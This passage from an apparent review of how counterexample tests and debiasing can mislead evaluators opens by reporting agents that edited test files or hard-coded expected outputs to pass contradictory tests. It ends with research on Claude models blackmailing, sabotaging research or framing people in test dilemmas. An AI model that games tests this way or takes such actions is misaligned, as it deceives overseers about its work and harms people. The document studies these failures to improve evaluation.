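*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. One version of each task changes the result that a test expects, and another adds a test that conflicts with an existing one. An agent that follows the specification will fail, so the right score is zero and each pass shows that the agent exploited the tests. Some agents edited the test files, while others wrote code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected results.

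On tasks adapted from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with a changed test and 54% of those with conflicting tests. OpenAI's older o3 passed 49% of the tasks with conflicting tests. On a set of shorter programming problems, the strictest instructions, which told the agent to stop if the tests were wrong, cut GPT-5's pass rate from around 90% to 1%. Letting agents flag a task for human review also helped, reducing GPT-5's pass rate on the software tasks with conflicting tests from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%.

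The conflicting tests give clearer evidence. If a single test disagrees with the specification, an agent might reasonably think that the test is correct and the specification is out of date, as programmers sometimes do. That belief cannot justify a pass when two tests demand different results from the same input. A low cheating rate is harder to interpret, because the agent may only lack the skill to cheat. The rates also depend heavily on the instructions, so they describe a model's behavior under a particular prompt, not a fixed trait.

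The security startup Gray Swan publishes the results of its own safety tests of current agents in *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. These rates combine 25 scenarios and do not measure reliance on any one cue. An agent with a low overall rate could still cheat often in one scenario.

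## Why a high score for one shortcut does not establish resistance to others

Most datasets contain several spurious cues, and a counterexample set usually targets only one. A model that does well on the set may be using the intended rule, or it may be using another cue that still predicts the correct label in the set. The risk that it relies on another cue is greatest after debiasing, because penalising reliance on one cue does not in itself favour the intended rule over the remaining cues.

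### One label, three ways to predict it

In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) describe the problem in terms of three features that all predict the label in the training data. The intended rule depends on the task feature *t*. A debiasing method targets the spurious cue *w*₁, and nobody has noticed a second spurious cue, *w*₂. Penalising *w*₁ makes it less useful to the model, but *t* and *w*₂ still predict the label as well as before. If *w*₂ is easier to learn than *t*, the model will probably switch to *w*₂.

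A model's reliance on one shortcut, *w*₂, can rise above its original level once another shortcut, *w*₁, stops helping it get training items right. While *w*₁ is available, the model already gets most of those items right, so it has little to gain from learning *w*₂.

A test for *w*₁ cannot show which feature a model uses instead. Suppose a task has two possible answers and two cues, each of which matches the right answer on 90% of items, independently of the other. The table gives the accuracy of three models on a test for each cue.

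| Model uses | *w*₁ right | *w*₁ wrong | *w*₂ right | *w*₂ wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only *w*₁ | 100% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Only *w*₂ | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| *t*, with 10% error | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The last two models get identical scores on the test for *w*₁. A test for *w*₂ would separate them, but only someone who knows about *w*₂ can build one. The test for *w*₁ is slightly more informative if its items happen to lack *w*₂. The model that uses only *w*₂ would then score about 50% on both halves, which shows that it cannot do the task but does not show what it was relying on.

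### Six datasets with planted cues

Real datasets may contain unnoticed cues, so Ravichander and colleagues planted both cues themselves. Three of their six datasets consist of pairs of number sequences. In Greater Number, the model decides whether the first number in one sequence is larger than the first in the other. In Sum Numbers, it compares the sums of the first five numbers, and in Factorization it decides whether either sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13. The other three consist of English sentences and require knowledge of synonyms and antonyms, reasoning with "and" and "or", or the common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.

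In the number datasets, *w*₁ is an added "1" for one label and an added "2" for the other. The second cue, *w*₂, is which numbers match between the sequences, the last ones for one label and the second-to-last ones for the other. The sentences contain similar cues. In the synonym dataset, for example, *w*₁ is the word "like" or "love" in place of "hate", and *w*₂ is whether both sentences begin with the same phrase.

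The researchers trained BERT on each dataset with three debiasing methods. Each method uses a "teacher", which predicts the label from *w*₁ alone. *Reweighting* weights each training item by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the teacher assigns to the right answer. An item with *p* = 0.9 counts one fifth as much as an item without the cue, where *p* = 0.5. *Product of experts* combines the teacher's predictions with the model's during training, so the model gains little from learning what the teacher already predicts.

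*Confidence regularisation* starts with an ordinary trained model and trains a new one to copy its predictions in a less confident form. If the first model gives an answer the probability *z*, the new model's target is

*z*^(1 − *p*) / (*z*^(1 − *p*) + (1 − *z*)^(1 − *p*))

With *z* = 0.99 and *p* = 0.9, for instance, the target is only 0.61.

Ravichander and colleagues measured reliance on a cue by how often a model's answer agreed with the one the cue suggested. The cues were unrelated to the right answers in this measurement, so a model that ignored a cue would agree with it about half the time. On Sum Numbers, reweighting shifted the model's reliance from *w*₁ to *w*₂. Agreement with *w*₁ fell from 0.978 to 0.499, while agreement with *w*₂ rose from 0.606 to 0.904. Accuracy on items with neither cue fell slightly, from 0.830 to 0.801.

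The table shows agreement with *w*₂ for all six datasets, and accuracy on items with neither cue.

| Dataset | *w*₂, standard training | *w*₂, reweighting | *w*₂, product of experts | *w*₂, confidence regularisation | Accuracy, standard training | Best accuracy after debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater Number | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.603 | 0.587 | 0.945 | 0.940 |
| Sum Numbers | 0.606 | 0.904 | 0.627 | 0.563 | 0.830 | 0.808 |
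| Factorization | 0.687 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.760 | 0.499 | 0.500 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.750 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.825 | 0.676 | 0.701 |
| Logic | 0.637 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.627 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Common sense | 0.727 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.652 | 0.502 | 0.511 |

Agreement with *w*₂ rose in 15 of the 18 cases. The three exceptions all involve confidence regularisation, and the one on the logic dataset is a fall of only 0.01. Accuracy on the cue-free items fell in all three, so none of them shows better use of the intended rule. On the common-sense dataset, the model still agreed with *w*₁ 68% of the time. Confidence regularisation seems to have made the models less certain without teaching them much.

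The size of the switch depends on both the task and the method. On Greater Number, where *t* is just a comparison of two numbers, agreement with *w*₂ rose by at most 0.07. On Factorization, which BERT could not do at all, reweighting and product of experts led it to follow *w*₂ almost every time. On Sum Numbers, reweighting raised agreement with *w*₂ by 0.30, but product of experts raised it by only 0.02.

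The logic results are the most worrying for anyone who relies on a single test. After reweighting, the model got 99.7% of the cue-free items right, so it could clearly apply the intended rule. Yet its answers matched *w*₂ 90% of the time when that cue was present. Neither a test for *w*₁ nor a test without cues would have revealed this reliance on *w*₂.

In another experiment, Ravichander and colleagues left *w*₂ out, so *w*₁ was the only planted cue. Reweighting then raised accuracy on Greater Number from 86.7% to 95.5%. On Factorization and the common-sense dataset, no method got above 53%, about what guessing would give. Removing a cue can therefore help only models that are able to learn the task.

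These experiments give unusually clear evidence of switching because the researchers controlled both cues. They are less informative about how often models switch in practice, since real cues may be weaker or harder to learn than an added number. The main results come from BERT, but the researchers found the same pattern with DeBERTa-large, a newer model.

### VQA-CP and the nine tests of VQA-VS

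VQA-CP v2, the best-known counterexample set for visual question answering, uses real questions and photographs to test whether models rely on the link between the type of question and the answer. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues made it in 2018 by dividing an existing dataset, VQA v2, into new training and test parts. Within each type of question, the answers that are common in one part are uncommon in the other. For example, if "tennis" is the usual answer to "what sport" questions in training, it will often be wrong in the test.

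Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* that a good score on this test shows resistance to only one cue. A model could instead associate answers with a word later in the question, such as "banana" with "yellow", or with an object in the picture, such as a racket with "tennis". They therefore built VQA-VS, which has nine counterexample sets. Four of these test for reliance on cues in the question, two for reliance on objects in the picture, and three for reliance on combinations of both.

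They first divided the questions from VQA v2 at random, with 70% for training, 5% for choosing between versions of a model and 25% for testing. To find the most informative word in each question, they calculated

MI(*w*, *a*) = log(*f*(*w*, *a*) / (*f*(*w*) × *f*(*a*)/*K*))

Here *f*(*w*) is the number of items with the word, *f*(*a*) the number with the answer, *f*(*w*, *a*) the number with both, and *K* the total number of items. The fraction compares how often the word and answer occur together with how often they would by chance. A similar calculation identifies the most informative object in each picture.

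Next, Si and colleagues grouped the test questions that share a cue and looked for groups dominated by a few answers. They measured balance with normalised entropy, −Σ *p* log *p* / log *M*, where *p* is each answer's share and *M* is the number of different answers. It is 1 when all the answers are equally common. If 100 "what color" questions about vases have the answer "white" 70 times and "blue", "red" and "green" 10 times each, it is about 0.68. They treated any group below 0.9 as unbalanced.

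The counterexample set includes the questions from each unbalanced group whose answers occur less than 1.2 times as often as the group's average answer. In the vase example, the average answer occurs 25 times, so the limit is 30 occurrences, and the 30 questions about blue, red and green vases are included. This method leaves the training data unchanged, unlike VQA-CP v2, where the answer frequencies in the training set are almost the reverse of those in the test set.

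The table compares three systems. UpDn is a standard VQA model. LMH, applied here to UpDn, is a debiasing method related to product of experts that discourages the model from using the question type to predict answers. LXMERT is a model pretrained on a large collection of images and text.

| Test | UpDn | UpDn with LMH | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v2 | 41.57 | 52.01 | 47.19 |
| VQA-VS: question type | 32.43 | 33.36 | 36.46 |
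| VQA-VS: keyword | 45.10 | 43.97 | 51.95 |
| VQA-VS: two keywords | 56.06 | 54.76 | 64.17 |
| VQA-VS: question type and keyword | 55.29 | 53.23 | 63.22 |
| VQA-VS: object | 33.39 | 33.72 | 37.69 |
| VQA-VS: two objects | 41.31 | 41.39 | 46.40 |
| VQA-VS: question type and object | 46.45 | 46.15 | 53.54 |
| VQA-VS: keyword and object | 54.29 | 51.14 | 62.46 |
| VQA-VS: all three | 56.92 | 54.97 | 67.44 |
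| Mean of the nine sets | 46.80 | 45.85 | 53.70 |
| VQA-VS ordinary test | 65.20 | 56.89 | 72.21 |

LMH scored 10.4 points higher than UpDn on VQA-CP v2 but averaged about 1 point lower across the nine sets. It beat UpDn on only three of them, each by less than a point. It also scored 8 points lower on the ordinary test.

LMH gained only 0.9 points on the question-type test, even though that test targets the same cue as VQA-CP v2. So besides resistance to one cue failing to spread to others, much of the gain on VQA-CP v2 seems specific to that test, probably because some methods benefit from the way it reverses the answers. Si and colleagues also trained LMH separately on each dataset, so the comparison concerns the method rather than a single trained model.

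Where LMH helped depended on which cue it targeted. When it targeted the whole question, it scored higher than UpDn on five test sets, all involving keywords, but a point lower on the question-type set. A version that targeted the image scored lower than UpDn on all nine sets.

The nine sets overlap, and 79% of the questions in the question-type set also appear in the object set, so their results are not independent. Rare answers are also harder to learn simply because the training data contain fewer examples of them. UpDn's drop from 65% on the ordinary test to 32% on the question-type set therefore overstates its use of that shortcut.

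### Two cues in one picture

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found the same kind of switch in image classifiers. They trained models to separate urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks, using a dataset called UrbanCars. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a background, such as an alley or a forest road, with another object beside it, such as a fireplug or a cow. In the training pictures, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of the pictures and neither does in 0.25%. The test pictures contain every combination equally often.

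Li and colleagues measured how far accuracy drops from its level on pictures with the usual mix of cues when the background, the object or both are uncommon for the type of car. Some debiasing methods need labels for the cue in every training picture, and the researchers supplied labels for one cue or both. The table gives results for two of these four methods, Group DRO and DI. Group DRO concentrates on the combination of label and cue with the highest loss, while DI uses the cue labels differently. A negative number means accuracy was higher than on pictures with the usual mix.

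| Method | Labelled cue | Drop: uncommon background | Drop: uncommon object | Drop: both uncommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| DI | Background | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
| DI | Object | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 |
| DI | Both | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

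When given labels for only one cue, all four methods relied less on that cue and more on the other, whichever cue was labeled. The increase was largest for a method that balances the groups by resampling the pictures. When it had only the object labels, its drop for uncommon backgrounds rose from 15.4 to 60.2 points.

A researcher who looks only at worst-group accuracy can miss this change. In the worst group, where both cues are uncommon, DI with background labels raises accuracy from about 29% under standard training to about 70%. But on pictures where only the object is uncommon, accuracy falls from about 87% to 68%.

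Methods that don't use labels can also switch cues, depending on when they identify the difficult items. JTT trains a model briefly, then trains a second one with more weight on the pictures that the first got wrong. When the first model trained for one pass through the data, the second relied less on backgrounds than a model with standard training did, and slightly more on objects. When the first trained for two passes, the second relied more on backgrounds and less on objects than the standard model, with accuracy drops of 23.3 points for backgrounds and 5.3 for objects. Li and colleagues traced this to the order in which standard training picks up the cues. After one pass of standard training, the model's answers matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61%, but after two passes both figures were about 71%.

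The researchers also found a cue in ImageNet, a popular dataset, that shows how long *w*₂ can go unnoticed. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently from the websites of carton factories. None of the carton pictures in the validation set, which researchers use for testing, has one. Li and colleagues made a test called ImageNet-W by adding a faint watermark to every validation picture. The overall accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

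Debiasing against one ImageNet cue sometimes increased reliance on another, but these results are much weaker than those from UrbanCars. Training on pictures with altered textures reduced reliance on texture but raised the watermark's benefit for cartons from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the six-point increase amounts to three pictures. Training on watermarked pictures greatly reduced reliance on the watermark. The drop on a test for background cues rose from 5.19 to 5.34 points, but that increase may well be chance.

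Li and colleagues propose a method, Last Layer Ensemble, that handles several cues at once. It alters the training pictures in a different way for each known cue, for instance by swapping backgrounds. It then trains a separate final layer on each kind of altered picture, because a single layer trained on all of them does worse. Another layer estimates which kind of alteration a new picture resembles and weights the final layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reduced the drops to 2.1 points for backgrounds, 2.7 for objects and 5.9 for both, with hardly any loss of overall accuracy.

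The method does not need cue labels for individual pictures, but someone still has to know what the cues are and how to alter them. The tests cover the same cues that the method targets, so they cannot show whether reliance on an unknown cue increased.

### Smaller and less consistent side effects

Training a model against one shortcut can slightly lower its score on a test for another. Moosavi, de Boer and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures*, trained BERT on MNLI and used product of experts to discourage reliance on word overlap. The model's accuracy on HANS rose by 6 to 16 points, depending on the category, but its accuracy on MNLI items that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong fell from 75.3% to 73.2%. Targeting hypothesis-only cues instead raised accuracy on those items to 77.8%. It also slightly raised accuracy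 in all three HANS categories, though most of these gains were small compared with the variation between training runs.

Moosavi and colleagues also found that a shortcut can appear even when the cue is absent from the task's data. In the SWAG test, a model chooses the most likely continuation of a description from four options. A classifier that used only word overlap scored 26%, about the same as guessing, so an audit of the SWAG data would not have flagged word overlap as a possible *w*₂. The researchers then replaced one wrong option with a copy of the description, changing one name. BERT, trained on the original SWAG data, scored 7.9%, far below chance. That set has only 190 items, but BERT also scored below chance on 7,476 items with one verb replaced by its opposite.

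Debiasing becomes harder with more cues. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, placed handwritten digits in a grid with seven cues, including the colour of the digit, the background and the shapes in the other cells. Each cue matched the digit 70% of the time in training. Standard training scored 42.0% on test pictures where the cues were uninformative. Five methods that received labels for one cue at a time averaged between 27.2% and 40.6%. Three of them partly resisted the labelled cue but still relied on the unlabelled ones.

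Even with labels for all seven cues, these methods scored below standard training. One likely reason is that seven cues with ten values each have ten million combinations, nearly all of which have no training pictures. LFF, a method that needs no cue labels, did much better, scoring 56.6%. It trains one network to exploit whatever is easy to learn and trains a second with more weight on the items that are hard for the first. But LFF scored below standard training when Shrestha and colleagues used it to classify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and on UrbanCars it increased reliance on the object beside the car.

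Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, looked for side effects of reducing social stereotypes in language models. They applied four techniques to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. One technique added an instruction to the prompt, one edited some of the model's parameters, and two removed part of the model's internal activity as it ran. The researchers used each technique to target stereotypes about gender, race, religion or profession, then tested the model for all four kinds of stereotype.

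Their test, StereoSet, gives a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and three continuations: a stereotype, its opposite and something unrelated. The main score is

ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS)/50

The language modeling score (LMS) is the percentage of items on which the model prefers at least one of the relevant continuations to the unrelated one. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage on which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, so 50% is ideal. The score for the targeted kind of stereotype improved significantly in 20.6% of 160 experiments, while scores for the other three kinds became significantly worse in 31.5% of evaluations.

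This is good evidence that targeted changes have side effects, but weaker evidence that models exchange one stereotype for another. ICAT combines stereotyping and coherence in one score, so it can fall because a model has become worse at recognising relevant sentences. For example, a model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 scores 72, and so does a less coherent but less stereotyped model with an LMS of 80 and an SS of 55. The techniques also often failed to improve scores for the stereotypes they targeted. When they targeted stereotypes about professions, the score for professions fell by an average of 3.2 points.

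Some side effects were beneficial, and the largest, both beneficial and harmful, concerned religion, for which the test has only 78 items. StereoSet also differs from a counterexample set because neither the stereotype nor its opposite is a right answer. Still, evaluators who tested only the targeted stereotype would have missed most of the changes.

### Cues that stay readable inside a model

A model that stops following a cue may still represent it internally. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal representation of each item. In one test, the probe predicted whether all of the hypothesis's words appeared in the premise. The researchers measured how many bits were needed to transmit the correct answers with the probe's help and reported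 the result as a compression ratio, where 1 means that the probe does not reduce the number of bits and higher numbers mean that the cue is easier to read from the representation.

| BERT model | Compression: word overlap | HANS: non-entailed overlap items | Compression: subsequence | HANS: non-entailed subsequence items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on MNLI | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Standard training on MNLI | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
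| Debiased model with the highest subsequence score | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

All eight debiased models trained on MNLI did better than the standard model on these HANS items, and the cues were easier to read in all eight. Strengthening one debiasing method also made the cues easier to read. If debiasing worked by removing information about the cues, one would expect them to become harder to read.

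The pattern is less consistent elsewhere. Across three datasets and three cues, Mendelson and Belinkov calculated seven correlations between how much models improved on the counterexamples and how easy the cue was to read. Six were positive, but the one for negation words in MNLI was negative. Each calculation used only six to eight models, and none of the correlations would be significant at the 5% level on its own. Two of the methods trained on SNLI also improved HANS scores without making word overlap easier to read.

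Ravichander and colleagues point out that a model does not necessarily use a readable cue. A model may need to represent word overlap to handle it correctly, since it must notice that two sentences share their words before checking whether the words play the same roles. Mendelson and Belinkov accept that greater readability is not always bad, but their result shows that a high HANS score does not establish that the model has lost access to the cue. Later training that rewarded the cue might bring the shortcut back, though they did not test this.

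### Evidence that resistance can spread

Debiasing against several known cues at once can work. When Li and colleagues supplied labels for both UrbanCars cues, all four methods reduced reliance on both, although accuracy on the usual mix of pictures fell from 97.6% to between 71.1% and 91.6%. *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi, 2025) reports better results with a different method. It trains a separate network to recognise each cue, then trains the main model further, penalising it when small changes in the direction of those cues would affect its loss.

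Dwivedi and colleagues tested a method for suppressing known cues. In one test, a model classified people in photographs as male or female, with lipstick and heavy makeup as the cues. The method raised accuracy on cue-conflicting pictures from 89.1% to 94.5% for lipstick and from 84.7% to 92.0% for makeup. On another set of photographs, where the cues were sports equipment and kitchen objects, accuracy rose from about 65% and 67% to more than 83% for both. These results contradict the claim that suppressing one known cue must strengthen another. However, the method needs training labels for every cue, and the researchers tested only the cues they had labelled, so the results don't show what happens to unknown cues.

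Better pretraining may offer broader protection because it does not target any particular cue. LXMERT did better than UpDn on all nine VQA-VS sets, by 4 to 10.5 points. RoBERTa did better than BERT on all seven of Moosavi and colleagues' counterexample and stress tests, with a 20-point gain on the lexical overlap items in HANS. No debiasing method in either study improved as many scores by as much.

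These gains do not necessarily mean that the models relied less on shortcuts. LXMERT did better than UpDn on every kind of question, but its mean on the nine VQA-VS counterexample sets was 18.5 points below its ordinary score, about the same drop as UpDn's 18.4. Results on VQA-CP v2 would also have given the wrong impression of LMH and LXMERT, since LMH scored almost 5 points higher there.

Pretraining on more data can also have uneven effects. Li and colleagues tested SWAG, an image model pretrained on 3.6 billion pictures and unrelated to the language test of the same name. One version, with only its final layer retrained on ImageNet, lost 20 points on drawings and other unusual renderings of familiar objects, while a standard model of the same design lost 50. But it lost 10.4 points on the test for background cues, almost twice the standard model's 5.4. CLIP, which learns from pictures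 and their captions, did better than a comparable standard model on tests for watermarks, textures and backgrounds, but it still relied on all three to some extent.

A third approach is to make *t* easier to learn. Moosavi and colleagues annotated the training sentences with who did what to whom. BERT's scores rose on all seven tests, even though the annotations did not target any cue and were absent from the test items. But several gains were only about a point, and the annotations did not help RoBERTa, which already scored much higher than BERT without them.

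### When to expect transfer

Resistance is most likely to spread between variants of the same cue. For example, after training on other HANS-like templates, BERT handled subject-object swaps that were absent from that training, because all of the templates involve word overlap. There is much less reason to expect that training to help with the word "not", which a model can use as a cue without comparing the two sentences.

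For separate cues, a lot depends on how often they fail together. Most debiasing methods give more weight to items on which *w*₁ is wrong. If *w*₂ is usually wrong on those items as well, the extra weight discourages both shortcuts. Suppose a method gives equal total weight to the items where *w*₁ is right and those where it is wrong. The share of this weight on items where *w*₂ gives the right answer is then

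(*a* + *c*)/2

where *a* is the share of items with a correct *w*₁ on which *w*₂ is also correct, and *c* is the same share for items with an incorrect *w*₁. In UrbanCars, the two cues are independent, so *a* and *c* are both 0.95. The second cue remains 95% reliable after reweighting, and a switch to it is no surprise. If *a* were 0.99 and *c* were 0.20, *w*₂ would still match the label about 95% of the time in the original data. After reweighting, it would be right only about 60% of the time, and a model would gain little from it.

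The model must also be able to learn the intended rule. Removing the only planted cue improved BERT's accuracy on Greater Number but left its accuracy at chance on Factorization. An evaluator can first test whether the model can learn the rule by training it on data in which the known cues do not predict the label. If it still performs at chance, success on a counterexample set after debiasing probably comes from another cue.

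Even resistance to the same cue may not carry over to a different model. In Shrestha and colleagues' experiment, the network made little use of one of the seven cues, the digit's position in the grid. The accuracy gap between digits in their usual and unusual positions was 2.2 to 8.7 points, depending on the training method. When the researchers added layers that gave the network access to coordinates, the gap grew to between 11.1 and 25.6 points.

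## What happens when developers optimise for the test

A model's score on a counterexample set can rise while the model relies on the targeted cue just as much as before. This is worse than a switch to another cue, because the set then fails to detect even the shortcut it was built to detect. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) describe such a case in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* and treat it as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.

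A misleading rise can come about in at least four ways.

| Route | What raises the score | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the construction | The method uses a regularity in how the builders chose the items | Scores for the same model on ordinary items |
| Choosing by test score | Developers try many versions and keep the one that does best on the test | Scores on items that played no part in the choice |
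| Training on similar items | The model learns the pattern of the items | A test of the same ability in a different form |
| Leaked test items | The training data contain the items and their answers | Scores on newly written items |

None of these requires an intention to cheat, and developers may not even know that test items have leaked.

### Passing VQA-CP without looking at the picture

For each type of question in VQA-CP v2, the answer frequencies in the test are roughly the inverse of those in training. Teney and colleagues noticed that anyone who knows the training answers can therefore predict the test answers. To invert a set of frequencies, divide 1 by each share and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. Here is an invented example for questions that begin "How many":

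| Answer | Share in training | 1 ÷ share | Inverted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.67 | 11% |
| 2 | 30% | 3.33 | 22% |
| 3 | 10% | 10 | 67% |

Suppose the answer shares in the test are exactly the inverted training shares. A program that guesses at random in proportion to the training shares would be right 20% of the time. One that guesses in proportion to the inverted shares would be right about 51% of the time (0.11² + 0.22² + 0.67² ≈ 0.51). On ordinary questions, where the answers follow the training shares, the first program would score 46% and the second 20%.

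Teney and colleagues wrote both programs for the 65 question types in VQA-CP v2. They dropped rare answers from the inverted version because the inverse of a very small share is very large. Neither program uses the image or anything past the first few words of the question. The inverted version therefore relies entirely on the question type, the cue that VQA-CP v2 targets, but favours the less common answers for each type.

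They also tried two changes to UpDn, the standard VQA model. One removes the model's favourite answer at test time, so that it has to give its second choice. The other adds training examples that pair each question with a random image, and penalises the model for still giving the right answer a high probability:

loss = (usual loss on real pairs) + λ × (probability of the right answer with a random image)

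The penalty is meant to discourage answers based on the question alone, as many published debiasing methods do. A larger λ makes it stronger. The table gives accuracy in percent, with two published methods, RUBi and LMH, for comparison.

| Method | Held-out training questions | Test: all | Test: yes/no | Test: number | Test: other | VQA v2 after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUBi | – | 47.11 | 68.65 | 20.28 | 43.18 | 61.16 |
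| LMH | – | 52.01 | 72.58 | 31.12 | 46.97 | 56.35 |
| Random answers | 37.62 | 10.44 | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 | 31.98 |
| Random answers, inverted | 24.35 | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 27.52 |
| UpDn | 64.73 | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 59.93 |
| UpDn, favourite answer removed | 30.90 | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 31.84 |
| UpDn, random images, λ = 5 | 59.28 | 51.15 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 | 59.22 |
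| UpDn, random images, λ = 12 | 54.24 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 57.24 |

Inverted guessing beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. Removing UpDn's top answer nearly doubled its yes/no score without any change to the model.

### Three practices and their remedies

Teney and colleagues criticise three common practices in research on VQA-CP. The first is designing methods around how the test was made. Some methods use the question's opening words directly, and others push the model away from the answer the question suggests. With λ = 12, the random-image penalty raised UpDn's test score by 16.6 points, but its score on "other" questions, such as those about colours or objects, rose by only 0.25 points. Nearly all the gain came from questions that inverted guessing can answer.

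They propose concentrating on the "other" questions, which have too many possible answers for guessing to work. They point out that a simple classifier can tell the three kinds of question apart more than 99% of the time, so a developer could use inverted guessing for yes/no and number questions and a trained model for the rest. With the λ = 5 model, and given the mix of question types that the results imply, this combination would score about 57% overall, which is higher than anything in the table.

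The second practice is using the test set to choose between versions of a model. VQA-CP has no official validation set, a set of items for making such choices before the final test. Choosing by overall test score would favour λ = 12 over λ = 5, even though λ = 5 does better on the "other" questions and on ordinary data.

Choosing a model by its test score also inflates results through luck. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 60%, and tests them on 200 items. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best one will score about 66%. The risk is greater with VQA-CP because the settings that suit its reversed answers can be very different from those that suit ordinary data. Teney and colleagues note that a model may even score best before training or early in it, since random guessing can beat a trained model.

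The third practice hides the harm a method does on ordinary questions. Researchers usually check for this harm by retraining the model on VQA v2 and reporting that score. But answers are much more evenly balanced in VQA v2 than in VQA-CP, so a method that favours rare answers has less imbalance to reverse. UpDn with λ = 12 scored only 2.7 points below plain UpDn on VQA v2, but 10.5 points below it on 8,000 questions held out from VQA-CP's own training data. Teney and colleagues therefore recommend holding out these questions and testing the same trained model on them and on the VQA-CP test set, without retraining.

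They see a sign of some real improvement from the debiasing methods. With λ = 5, accuracy on "other" questions rose by 2.0 points on the test set and fell by 2.3 on held-out questions. The evidence is thin, though, and their own figures are somewhat inflated too, because they followed the common practice of reporting each model at its best point on the test.

### Training on cases like the test

McCoy and colleagues' retrained BERT scored 100% on HANS but failed on some templates left out of its training. A similar problem occurs with tests of how AI systems behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Anthropic's Claude models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. Its tests target bad behaviour rather than a spurious cue, so they are not counterexample sets. But it compares training on close copies of a test with training on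 something quite different, and then checks the results on a separate audit.

Each test put the model in charge of a task, gave it a strong goal and offered an unethical way to achieve it. The model could blackmail someone in one test, sabotage research in another and frame a person for a crime in the third. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which had finished its initial training before Anthropic published the scenarios.

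The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios. They trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not do what the scenario tempted it to do, but this had surprisingly little effect. They then generated new answers with extra instructions, such as being open about uncertainty and opposing deception, and deleted the instructions before training. The resulting answers discussed the ethics of the situation more often.

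In a third dataset, the user rather than the AI faced the dilemma and asked for advice. Claude drafted an answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Harmful actions on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
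| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more scenarios | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | – | 19% |

On these tests alone, the last two successful datasets look equally good, except that the advice dataset needed far less text. They differed on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment on the assessment's held-out measures, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues consider test-like training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

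Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same pattern. After training on the artificial scenarios, it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic had used the newer methods.

In a separate experiment, training on texts about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also cut the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, although neither the constitution nor the stories dealt specifically with the test scenarios. In experiments with smaller models, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

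It is less clear why advice carried over so well. The advice data differed from the tests in form, but the answers were also carefully rewritten, and without that step the rate of harmful actions was almost back to where it started. The better audit result could come from the different form, the better answers or both. The audit is also an imperfect standard. In a post on automating alignment research, Anthropic calls evaluations of this type "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

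Training a model on the kind of items a test contains is sometimes reasonable. Kutasov and colleagues accept it for narrow faults, such as weakness to a particular trick for getting around a model's safeguards. In such cases the test covers nearly all of the fault. If the test only samples a broader problem, a developer who trains on it needs another sample to find out whether the problem remains.

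### A measure that moved without the behaviour

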